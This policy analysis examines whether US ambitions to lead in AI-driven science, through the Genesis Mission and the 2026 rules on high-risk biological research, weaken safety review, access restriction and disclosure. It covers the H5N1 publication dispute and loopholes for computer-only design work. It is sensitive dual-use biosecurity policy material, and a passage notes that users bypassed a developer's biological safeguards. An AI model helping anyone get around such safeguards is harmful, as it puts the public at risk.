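# Whether national competitiveness goals in AI-driven science conflict with safety and responsible disclosure commitments

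## What governments want from AI in science, and what safety and disclosure norms ask

AI-driven science is research in which artificial intelligence (AI) does part of the work scientists once did themselves, such as predicting how a molecule will behave, proposing a new one, or planning and running experiments. The United States, the European Union and China all want to lead in AI. They link that lead to prosperity and military strength, and the United States is the most open about the military link. Much of this science is dual-use, meaning it has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm. For example, a model that helps chemists find drugs can also be used to find poisons. Scientists, companies and states have therefore promised to review risky work in advance, withhold some tools and tell the public what they learn about the dangers. Keeping those promises slows work and sometimes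 drives away customers, which gives governments that want to move quickly a reason to loosen them.

### What the tools do

Biology has some of the most advanced AI tools and the most developed debate about them. Biological AI models train on DNA, RNA or protein data and then predict or design biological sequences or structures. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives as examples AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models DNA at the scale of genomes. Developers also build general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini into agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of steps toward a goal. RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (Guerra et al., 2026) describes "AI co-scientists" that help to plan and execute laboratory tasks.

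Automated laboratories run experiments with little or no human participation, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service. When such a laboratory is connected to an AI model, the AI system proposes a hypothesis, robots test it, and the system interprets the result and chooses the next experiment. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, the White House memorandum on research budgets for fiscal year 2028, Kratsios and Vought (2026) tell federal agencies to propose investments in these AI-connected laboratories, in large models for particular scientific fields, and in the datasets to train those models.

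The Congressional Research Service notes that some developers expect AI to speed up the life sciences, while other observers play down what current applications can do. In silico research, which is done entirely on a computer, yields predictions, but someone still has to make the DNA and test it. This lab work is also an obstacle for would-be attackers, though the Belfer Center thinks it is becoming less of one as equipment, services and open-source tools spread.

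Guerra sorts the dangers by what an attacker gets from the model. The model may give uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with it than with other resources such as the internet. It may also help someone get past the controls on dangerous materials or design an agent that has never occurred in nature.

### Why states want to lead

The economic argument for AI in science starts with declining research productivity. According to the Belfer Center, the number of approved drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2012. If AI reverses this decline, the country where that happens first gets the patents, factories and jobs. Kratsios (2026) warns in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report to the president, that global competitors "are racing to challenge our leadership". The Genesis Mission, the US national programme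 for AI in science, aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

The White House science office, directed by Michael Kratsios, also produced the military version of the argument, the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, notes that it is the first document with that title since the Clinton administration's in 1995. The strategy calls leadership in science and technology "itself a national security objective". It lists AI among the priorities for the battlefield and biotechnology among the means of countering biological weapons. It argues that when nobody can yet foresee a technology's effects, a leading country is less likely to be surprised by another's breakthrough, and it rules out stopping progress as a form of protection.

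The same strategy leaves some room for caution. It calls for agencies to remove unnecessary burdens "while protecting safety and security", and it cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons as cases where mutual restraint served American interests. But its security provisions mostly concern theft. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) highlights the automated vetting of research proposals and the continuous monitoring of funded projects, both meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting American work. A project can pass every check on its foreign ties and still be dangerous to the public.

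Similar ambitions exist elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the European Commission's stated aim of becoming a global leader in AI. It also cites scholarship arguing that Chinese regulators used their campaign against internet platforms to push those companies toward core technologies, including AI.

### Three kinds of obligation

Safety review assesses possible harm before research is funded or a model is released. For laboratory work in the United States, it is usually a condition of government funding, so it has the most force over people who want that money. The current conditions date from July 2026 and cover "dangerous gain-of-function" research, the riskiest of the experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. For AI models, review before release is mostly a voluntary promise. OpenAI, for instance, published a framework in May 2026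 describing how it assesses biological and other severe risks, but the Belfer Center finds no comprehensive federal regime that requires such a review or lets an official stop a release.

Restriction means keeping a dangerous model, dataset, method or material away from people who might misuse it. Managed access, a moderate form of restriction, limits access to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, with more checks for riskier material. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall those copies, so any decision to restrict the model has to come before release.

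Law plays a larger role here, but its coverage is patchy. The Federal Select Agent Program carries enforceable penalties but covers only certain biological agents and toxins. Classification covers state secrets. Export control, a government's legal power to forbid or license transfers of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners, applies more broadly. Funding conditions add some coverage. Under a November 2026 policy, recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that screen both the order and the customer. The Congressional Research Service observes that the policy's duties fall on suppliers and buyers, and not necessarily on the developers of the AI tools that produce the designs. Where none of these rules apply, whoever built a model or dataset generally decides whether to withhold it.

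Public accountability covers publishing safety test results, reporting incidents, and responsible disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a danger before telling everyone else. At the US federal level, it relies heavily on voluntary promises because Congress has passed no law creating broad authority over AI. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments require leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings, and answer to a public agency. In September 2026, the company reported that people had bypassed its models' biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. It described these people as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

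These obligations can conflict. A full account of what a model can do may serve as instructions for misuse, while strict enough limits on disclosure prevent outsiders from checking the developer's claims. Two disputes were about this conflict long before AI played much part in it.

### NSDD-189: classify it or leave it alone

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring technology from US universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, investigated in 1982. It found a significant transfer of technology to the Soviet Union, but judged that little of it came through universities and open scientific communication.

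The Reagan White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also called National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. This means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The products of such research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the mechanism is classification, and the funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before awarding the grant. In announcing the policy, the White House (1985) cited widespread concern that controls on sensitive technology could restrain the open exchange of basic science.

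The rule is clear, but it leaves little room for managed access, which is neither secrecy nor publication, and it does not cover a company's proprietary research. The text also makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identifies a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. Even so, the principle lasted. *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, a page from the Association of American Universities, carries a later Defense Department memorandum that applies it to contracted research.

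A country that wants to lead in science must still decide how much to disclose. Reagan's officials started from much the same premise as the strategists of 2026, calling scientific leadership "an essential element in our economic and physical security", and they concluded that American science needed free exchange to stay strong.

### The H5N1 papers

The harder test came in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each found mutations that let H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza research. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work, according to its *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts*. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

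The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee whose advice does not bind the US government, recommended on 20 December that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods. Its chair, Paul Keim, called the worst-case scenarios "just enormous" in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The journals agreed in principle, on the condition that the government develop a mechanism for handling the withheld material, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. By the end of March, the board was still describing a "pressing need" for controlled access and the legal questions that stood in its way.

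By then NSABB had changed its mind. The researchers had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and revised their manuscripts. The board's members unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after corrections, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority now thought the information would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to yield a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. They also expected it to help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's manuscript was "immediately and directly enabling" and that its benefits would come slowly if at all. One member, Michael Osterholm, criticised the process in a letter to the NIH, according to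 The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized*. The government sided with publication on 20 April, Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*.

The board therefore dropped its advice to redact. That same March, the government strengthened safety review by releasing a policy meant to catch dual-use problems in funded research before anyone had written a manuscript. National competitiveness hardly figures in the board's reasons. Its majority worried that other countries would see the United States as hoarding information useful to public health and would cooperate less.

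### Three positions on racing and safety

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that racing to lead in AI erodes safeguards and endangers every state if all of them do it. He calls the belief that states must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and he rejects the three assumptions behind it. The first is that a lead lasts, but the performance gap between US and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules badly slow innovation, but he finds that well-designed rules often help it. The third is that speed makes a country safer, but it also spreads the means to make biological weapons.

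Abiri's evidence is uneven. The shrinking gap concerns AI systems in general, and he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation deals with environmental rules. Limits on publication may affect laboratories quite differently from how limits on emissions affect factories. He is more persuasive on how politicians and companies use the race as an argument against rules, but one has to check whether that argument affected a particular rule in science.

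The Belfer Center holds that safety and leadership can support each other. It wants the United States to keep its lead over China, and it regards a catastrophic misuse of biology as a national security failure in its own right. It shares Abiri's distrust of voluntary safeguards, which it calls "vulnerable to competitive pressure". It proposes licensed private auditors for the most advanced models and screening of all synthetic DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), including orders from private customers. It concedes that overreaching rules could slow American medicine and AI, so its position depends on finding controls that stop attackers and barely affect everyone else. The report is better at listing such controls than at showing how much of a burden they would be.

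The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that restricting access to research mainly hurts one's own side. In Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, he said that the Fouchier result enabled nothing except more experiments, and that the best of these often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view. A list of approved readers would leave those scientists out. Kratsios makes a broader case from inside government. He says American regulators know well how to count the harm a new technology might do but are "blind to the costs of inaction", and he wants to restore "permissionless innovation". He also recommends testing new technologies under controlled conditions, and his examples of reform are nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and drones, not pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) lends some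 support with its forecast that federal licensing or review before publication might reduce the number and quality of studies.

Part of the disagreement is about how fast knowledge spreads, but fast spread supports both sides. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by sacrificing safety for a lead, but it may also gain little by withholding a result that others will soon find themselves.

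### What to ask of each case

Since these positions imply different things about what happens to a safety rule once a government decides to race, the rule is the thing to watch. Four questions apply to each case:

- Did the government or company drop the requirement, delay it, narrow it, keep it or strengthen it? A rule can keep its name and cover much less than before.
- Was competitiveness the reason, either stated in the decision or documented elsewhere?
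- Who gained access to the model, data or material, and who lost it?
- What did the public learn, and did it learn in time to object?

The second question is hard because the timing of events doesn't show that one caused another. In July 2026, Kratsios published his call for permissionless innovation, and the White House released its policy on high-risk biological research. That policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, takes part. This leniency may be a concession to the AI race, but there are other possible explanations. The policy implemented an executive order on the safety and security of biological research, and its drafters could have treated computational work leniently because a design harms nobody until someone builds it, or because computation is hard to police. A general dislike of regulation could also have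 produced both documents without either influencing the other.

Better evidence would be an order that gives competitiveness as its reason, a draft that changed after a company objected, or testimony from an official who was present for the decision. Comparing similar rules in other fields also helps. If one had the same outcome in a field with no foreign rival, the race probably did not decide it. Officials' stated reasons are not fully reliable, because an official may cite China when the real objection is cost, or have China in mind without mentioning it.

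## The Genesis Mission: the US national programme for AI in science

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Its opening paragraph justifies the mission by stating that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needs a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), lists "to win and stay ahead in the AI race" among the aims. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the programme would ensure that America is "the global leader in artificial intelligence", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

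Competitiveness was clearly the reason for the programme. It is harder to tell whether it also shaped the safety rules, because that depends on what the order requires and what it leaves out.

### What the Energy Department has to build

The order assigns the mission to the Department of Energy, which owns a network of national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers. The department must build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines computing power, scientific datasets, AI models for particular fields, simulation tools, and AI agents that explore designs and evaluate experiments. The platform must also include tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) calls the platform "closed-loop", meaning that the results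 of one experiment feed into the choice of the next.

Wright is responsible for carrying out the order, and Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, directs the programme. Kratsios coordinates the other agencies from the White House.

The deadlines were short. The secretary had 60 days to list at least twenty national challenges in fields that include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. He had 120 days to choose the first datasets and models and to plan cybersecurity for later data, and 240 days to review the robotic laboratories that AI could direct. By 21 August 2026, day 270, he had to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge.

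The department announced 26 challenges in February 2026, including biotechnology and AI-driven autonomous laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* (2026). By July the list had grown to 33. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) mentions two of the additions: designing weapons components with AI agents and scaling up biological discovery through autonomous experiments.

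The order provided no funding. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that an executive order can assign work but cannot create funding or legal authority. The department could start with $150 million that Congress had already appropriated for AI models in science, but anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need much more.

### What a closed loop can do

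OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a run of this kind in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without the living cells. The model designed recipes for the robots to test. After six rounds and 36,000 recipes, the companies reported a cost 40 percent below the previous best.

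Both companies had an interest in a good result, and a cheaper recipe for one protein is a narrow achievement. But the number of experiments matters for oversight, because a committee could not read 36,000 proposals one by one. It would have to approve the goal and limits of the run beforehand, or have software check each proposal before the robots act on it.

### Security is not the same as safety

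Security here means keeping out people who should not have access, such as foreign spies, thieves and hackers. Safety means preventing harm by people who do have access, or by the system itself. The two overlap, since checking a user's identity may keep out a terrorist as well as a spy. But a vetted scientist can still cause an accident, and an AI agent can propose something dangerous even if no one has tampered with it.

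The order has a good deal to say about security:

- **Classification, supply chains and cybersecurity.** The platform must meet "security requirements consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission". These include the rules for state secrets, protection against compromised hardware or software from suppliers, and federal standards against hacking.
- **Data access.** Collaborators from outside the government face "uniform and stringent" processes for using datasets, models and computers. They must comply with classification, privacy and export-control requirements.
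- **Vetting.** The department must set procedures "to ensure the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for everyone who seeks to use the platform.

It does not require dual-use review, biosafety assessment or testing models for dangerous capabilities. The word "safety" does not appear in it, and "risk" appears only in "risk-based", which describes security measures each time.

The secretary must also report to the president each year on six subjects: the platform's status, its integration across laboratories, its users and their training, research results, partnerships with companies, and any further authority or support the programme needs. None of these requires the secretary to report accidents, blocked requests or model tests, though he could use the last to ask for safety powers.

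Despite this omission, a laboratory that joins the programme keeps all its existing biosafety duties, because the order applies "consistent with applicable law". The order sets new rules to protect the platform from outsiders, but relies on existing or future rules to protect the public from harm caused by its use.

### One user and one experiment

Suppose a university virologist with a Genesis award wants to know how an animal virus might adapt to people. She asks an AI agent on the platform to design changes to one of the virus's proteins, then has an automated laboratory build and test them. Different rules apply at each step.

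| Step | Rules that apply | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| She logs in | The order's vetting clause and the conditions of her award | Her identity, her employer and her foreign ties |
| She opens a dataset | Classification, privacy and export control | Whether she may see the data |
| The agent designs changes on a computer | No safety rule in the order; perhaps safeguards that the model's developer chose to add | Whether the model refuses the request |
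| The laboratory orders DNA | The federal screening policy of November 2026 | The sequence and the customer |
| Robots build and test the designs | The July 2026 policy on high-risk research, and select-agent rules if the virus is on the list | The danger of the work |

*The Genesis Mission* (2026), the US Department of Energy's call for research proposals, sets strict conditions on foreign ties. It excludes "entities of concern", a legal category that includes companies on several US government lists, and anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". An institution that discovers such a person on its team has five business days to notify the department. Scientists do not have to be US citizens.

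The virologist passes all of these checks because she is who she claims to be and works for no hostile government. Any check on the danger of her experiment comes from rules outside the order. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the review under the research policy takes place before the award. This works well when a scientist can describe her experiments in advance, but in a closed loop the agent chooses most of them after the award, using results that the reviewers could not have seen. The order does not oblige the platform to stop or alert anyone if the third round of experiments points toward a more dangerous virus, so that duty would have to come from the research policy or her institution.

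The example is hypothetical, and most of the biology that the Energy Department funds is very different. Its call for proposals asks for AI that can "guide autonomous experimentation", but mainly to produce fuels, chemicals and better crops. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists a project to enlarge the database of known RNA structures fivefold and another to build tools for designing enzymes. Medical research, which joined the programme in July, is likely to come closer to the virologist's experiment. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, promising "responsible stewardship" in a "Bio Genesis Mission", but that phrase doesn't commit his agency to anything specific.

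### The AI Action Plan had biosecurity in it

In July 2025, four months before the order, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which was also about winning a race. Hendrix (2025) notes in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* that the plan promised the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI and called such data a "national strategic asset".

But the plan also had a section on biosecurity. It recommended that the government enforce a rule on buying synthetic DNA, instead of relying on voluntary promises. The proposed rule was much like the one that followed in November 2026. The plan also proposed that suppliers share data so that a customer turned away by one could not go to another. And it gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, a role in testing the most advanced models for national security risks, including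 biological ones.

The Genesis order repeats none of this and cites the plan only for "the need to invest in AI-enabled science". The wish to win can't fully explain the omission, because the plan had the same aim and still included biosecurity. The drafters may have thought biosecurity was being handled elsewhere, since Executive Order 14292, from May 2025, had already told the White House science office to rewrite the rules on dangerous research and DNA screening. They may also have wanted a short founding document, or worried that safety reviews would slow the programme. Competitiveness is a documented reason for the programme, but the order doesn't explain the omission, so it is only a possible reason for leaving biosecurity out.

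If the drafters were counting on the biology rules, those rules came late. The research policy appeared in July 2026, the same month the department announced its first 278 Genesis projects. The DNA screening policy followed in November, when there were 297 projects.

### What existed after a year

The department showed the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, thirty days before the deadline. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, and some of the audience felt let down, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. It presented a "Model Access Gateway", through which researchers can use leading AI models without a separate purchase: "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." Users sign in once through a federated identity, generally an account from their own institution. This makes the platform easy to join, but how well users are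 vetted depends partly on how carefully each university or company checked them.

The most important part of the order for managed access is its access rules, few of which are public. The 278 teams announced in July, from 342 institutions, get access as part of their awards. They must share data and models on the platform, where practical, with "other appropriately authorized users". *The Genesis Mission Platform*, the Department of Energy's public page on the system, says it will strengthen "U.S. competitiveness" but does not explain who qualifies as authorized or whether riskier biological tools need extra approval. Some products are publicly available, including the scientific programming aids described in *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*, for which open release seems reasonable.

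Gil has said more about attacks on the platform than about misuse by its users. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he described teams that use powerful AI to attack the system while others defend it. He said everything the department does has included such exercises "from day one". They are valuable, and poorly secured federal datasets would be a safety problem too, but the exercises test whether intruders can get in without showing what a model will do for an authorised user.

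The Genesis Mission has attracted partners more easily than public money. Its consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July to about 70 in November, and companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, including over $1.3 billion that the Defense Department planned for the 2027 fiscal year. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan and more than 5,000 research proposals, which Gil called a record for the department.

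Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap spending on Genesis-related work in three offices at about $467.8 million. In late November lawmakers had still not passed a budget for the 2027 fiscal year, and the department was running on the previous year's funding until 11 December. In an interview with Zhang (2026), published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis.

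The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026. The order requires the secretary to send it to the president but does not require publication, and there appears to be no public copy. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission (2026)* mentions two documents the department released for the anniversary, a progress report and a letter from Gil to the scientific community. The article describes both in terms of achievements and momentum, and does not identify either as the report to the president. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the department volunteered anything about safety beyond the six required subjects.

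### A chance to modernise oversight

Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law and AI in December 2025, saw the programme as an opportunity. They argued that government officials who build and run such a platform will learn how AI-driven science works, which they need to know before they can regulate it. They also noted that the Energy Department already has experience with large laboratories and sensitive research. In their view, a programme that speeds up biological research makes the overdue biosafety rules more urgent, so it could push the White House to finish them.

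They were cautious about how far this would go, and asked what would happen when a private scientist who isn't bound by the funding rules combines a federal model with her own laboratory work. Companies and universities can also build similar platforms that may be entirely outside federal oversight. These gaps matter more as the Genesis models and data improve.

The White House finished two of the overdue rules within a year, which fits their prediction. But this is weak evidence, because Executive Order 14292 had required both rules six months before Genesis existed.

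Biosecurity experts have been less hopeful about oversight in general, although those cited here were not replying to the institute. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke warned in *Science* that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists but that "the governance to safely steer it does not". Their warning, carried in a second edition of Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, was published alongside an experiment in which AI had designed working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The same digest summarises a *Washington Post* report that the administration's biodefense team had dwindled and that its new safeguards were late. The *Post* report is more damaging to the institute's argument, because an opportunity to modernise the rules is of little use if the people who would write and enforce them have left.

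The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, wants the government to fund the missing safety work. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, it calls for investment in "model evaluation and safeguards" together with disease surveillance and new medicines. The commission thus treats safety testing as something to build alongside the science, which would suit the Genesis Mission because it already has the computers, models and laboratories.

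Gil expects useful results in fusion energy and quantum computing to win over people who worry about AI, and he argues for moving quickly because of the competition with China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Such results would strengthen the case for the programme, but they would not show whether its biological tools are safe to share with thousands of researchers.

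Gil also wants Congress to write the Genesis Mission into law so that it outlasts the current administration. Such a law could require model testing before release, or require the annual report to cover accidents and misuse, without changing the programme's scientific goals. In the November interview with FedScoop, his case to Congress was about money.

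## US funding rules for dangerous biological research and their treatment of computer-only work

The Genesis order left the regulation of dangerous experiments to other rules. In biology, the broadest of these is a set of conditions on federal research funding, which the White House rewrote between May 2025 and July 2026. The new version bans funding for a class of laboratory experiments that earlier versions only required to be reviewed. It does not restrict computer-only work unless a partner in a country such as China takes part.

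### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

The rules had accumulated since the H5N1 dispute. *High Risk Research* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the main rules. They include policies on dual-use research and a pause, starting in autumn 2014, on funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2017 the White House science office recommended that agencies review the riskiest proposals before funding them.

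In May 2024 the Biden White House combined the rules on dual-use research and on pathogens altered in ways that could cause a pandemic into one policy. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Institutions could choose whether to review computational work, because the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* puts research with in silico models under "Voluntary Guidance".

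President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). He complained in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that the Biden administration had allowed dangerous gain-of-function research with "insufficient levels of oversight".

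The 120-day deadline was 2 September 2025. The science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, 321 days late, and the government released it on 28 July, 329 days late.

The order had suspended federal funding for the most worrying experiments, so the delay did not leave them unsupervised. Medical researchers learned the terms that June from NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), which announced the termination or suspension of affected awards. They still had no procedure for getting a project cleared. No document ties the delay to competitiveness, and the *Washington Post*'s report of a dwindling biodefense team suggests a simpler cause, a shortage of staff.

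### What the policy bans

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by its outcomes and its consequences. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules;
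- disrupting a helpful immune response or making vaccination less effective;
- helping the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. This condition narrows the ban considerably, because "biological agent" covers any microorganism or toxin that can harm any living thing. For example, changing the host range of a virus that infects only bacteria would produce one of the seven outcomes, and the experiment would fall outside the ban only because it would not have serious consequences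 for society.

Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of named pathogens, which were easy to check but didn't cover anything unlisted. The new approach can cover an unfamiliar agent, but scientists have to judge for themselves whether their work qualifies.

Research that meets the full definition gets no federal money at home or abroad. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes but may not, can still get funding after a review:

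1. Before applying, the lead scientist declares in writing whether the work may fall into either category. If it may, she and a committee at her institution make a first assessment of its risks and benefits.
2. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome.
3. A single review body for the whole government recommends for or against funding, normally within 90 days. Expedited reviews, for emergencies and national security, should take no more than 30.
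4. The agency decides.

Federal agencies set up this body, and officials sit on it alongside experts, although the policy calls it "independent". It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, omitting sensitive details. This improves public accountability, since GAO had found that the health department did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

The scientist's duties continue after the award. If her work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and notify her institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule would apply to the virologist with the Genesis award, but she would have to notice the danger herself. The policy does not require software to monitor the robots' experiments.

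A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-sciences money. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. A false declaration could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises obtaining government money by deception, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

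The ban applies only to federally funded research. Universities and companies that receive federal life-sciences funding must also evaluate their privately funded work and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects each year. The government encourages, but does not require, institutions without such funding to adopt similar procedures, although failing to do so may hurt their later applications for federal funding. A complete ban would require an act of Congress.

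*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives mid-November 2026 as the start date. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November, but another gives them 180, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that the old suspension lasts until the guidance and the review body are in place. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries up to 16 November, includes no such guidance from NIH and describes the flagged projects as still paused, almost seventeen months after the pause began.

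### Where computer-only work and foreign partners fit

The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research unless an entity of concern is involved. Such research includes building models and software, and using them to design new forms of biological agents. The rules on dangerous research apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a covered agent that resulted from this work. The White House science office must convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI overlap.

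Computer-only work is not prohibited, but institutions may still have to review it. The policy counts bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, as life sciences research, and institutions with federal funding must evaluate all such research against the policy's definitions. However, dangerous gain-of-function research must be research "with a biological agent", and a computer-only project has none, so a university could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to review. Agencies could clarify in their guidance whether review is required.

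Foreign work falls under a separate category, "international research of concern". The government will not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Agencies may fund potentially threatening research in other countries only after assessing the risk and the local institution's oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) names China and Iran as examples of countries of concern. The virologist Wain-Hobson pointed out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy came out without a full list. Officials had 120 days to draw one up.

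Suppose a team in Ohio wants federal money to train a model that predicts which mutations would let an animal influenza virus infect people, and then use it to design new variants. Later, the team wants to build and test the best ones. Another team wants to model how yeast makes a harmless enzyme. Each team could work alone or with a laboratory in China.

| Project | American team alone | With a partner laboratory in China |
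|---|---|---|
| Influenza model and designs, on a computer only | Eligible for funding | No federal funding |
| Building and testing the influenza designs | No funding if dangerous; possible after review if potentially dangerous | No federal funding |
| Yeast enzyme model, on a computer only | Eligible for funding | No federal funding |

If the American team works alone, the outcome under the funding rules depends on how hazardous the work is, but only once the team proposes to make something. With the Chinese partner, the outcome is the same for the yeast model and the influenza virus, regardless of hazard.

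The ban depends more on location and affiliation than on citizenship. A Chinese citizen working in the Ohio laboratory would not trigger it, although other security checks might apply to her. The ban does little to keep the influenza model out of China if the Ohio team publishes it for anyone to download. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy has no specific rule on releasing a trained model.

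### Why computation got an exemption

The policy does not explain the exemption. One possible reason is to protect American AI research. That would fit the policy's opening sentence, which links life sciences research to "global leadership in biotechnology". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* discusses the exemption alongside the Genesis Mission, but quotes no official who connects them.

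The 2024 policy is stronger evidence against this explanation. A different administration had already left computational work to voluntary guidance eighteen months before the Genesis Mission existed. The change in 2026 was fairly small. That guidance ended with the rest of the 2024 policy, and the government promised a monitoring group instead. Officials also imposed a laboratory ban that microbiologists expect to hold back American research, despite wanting the country to lead.

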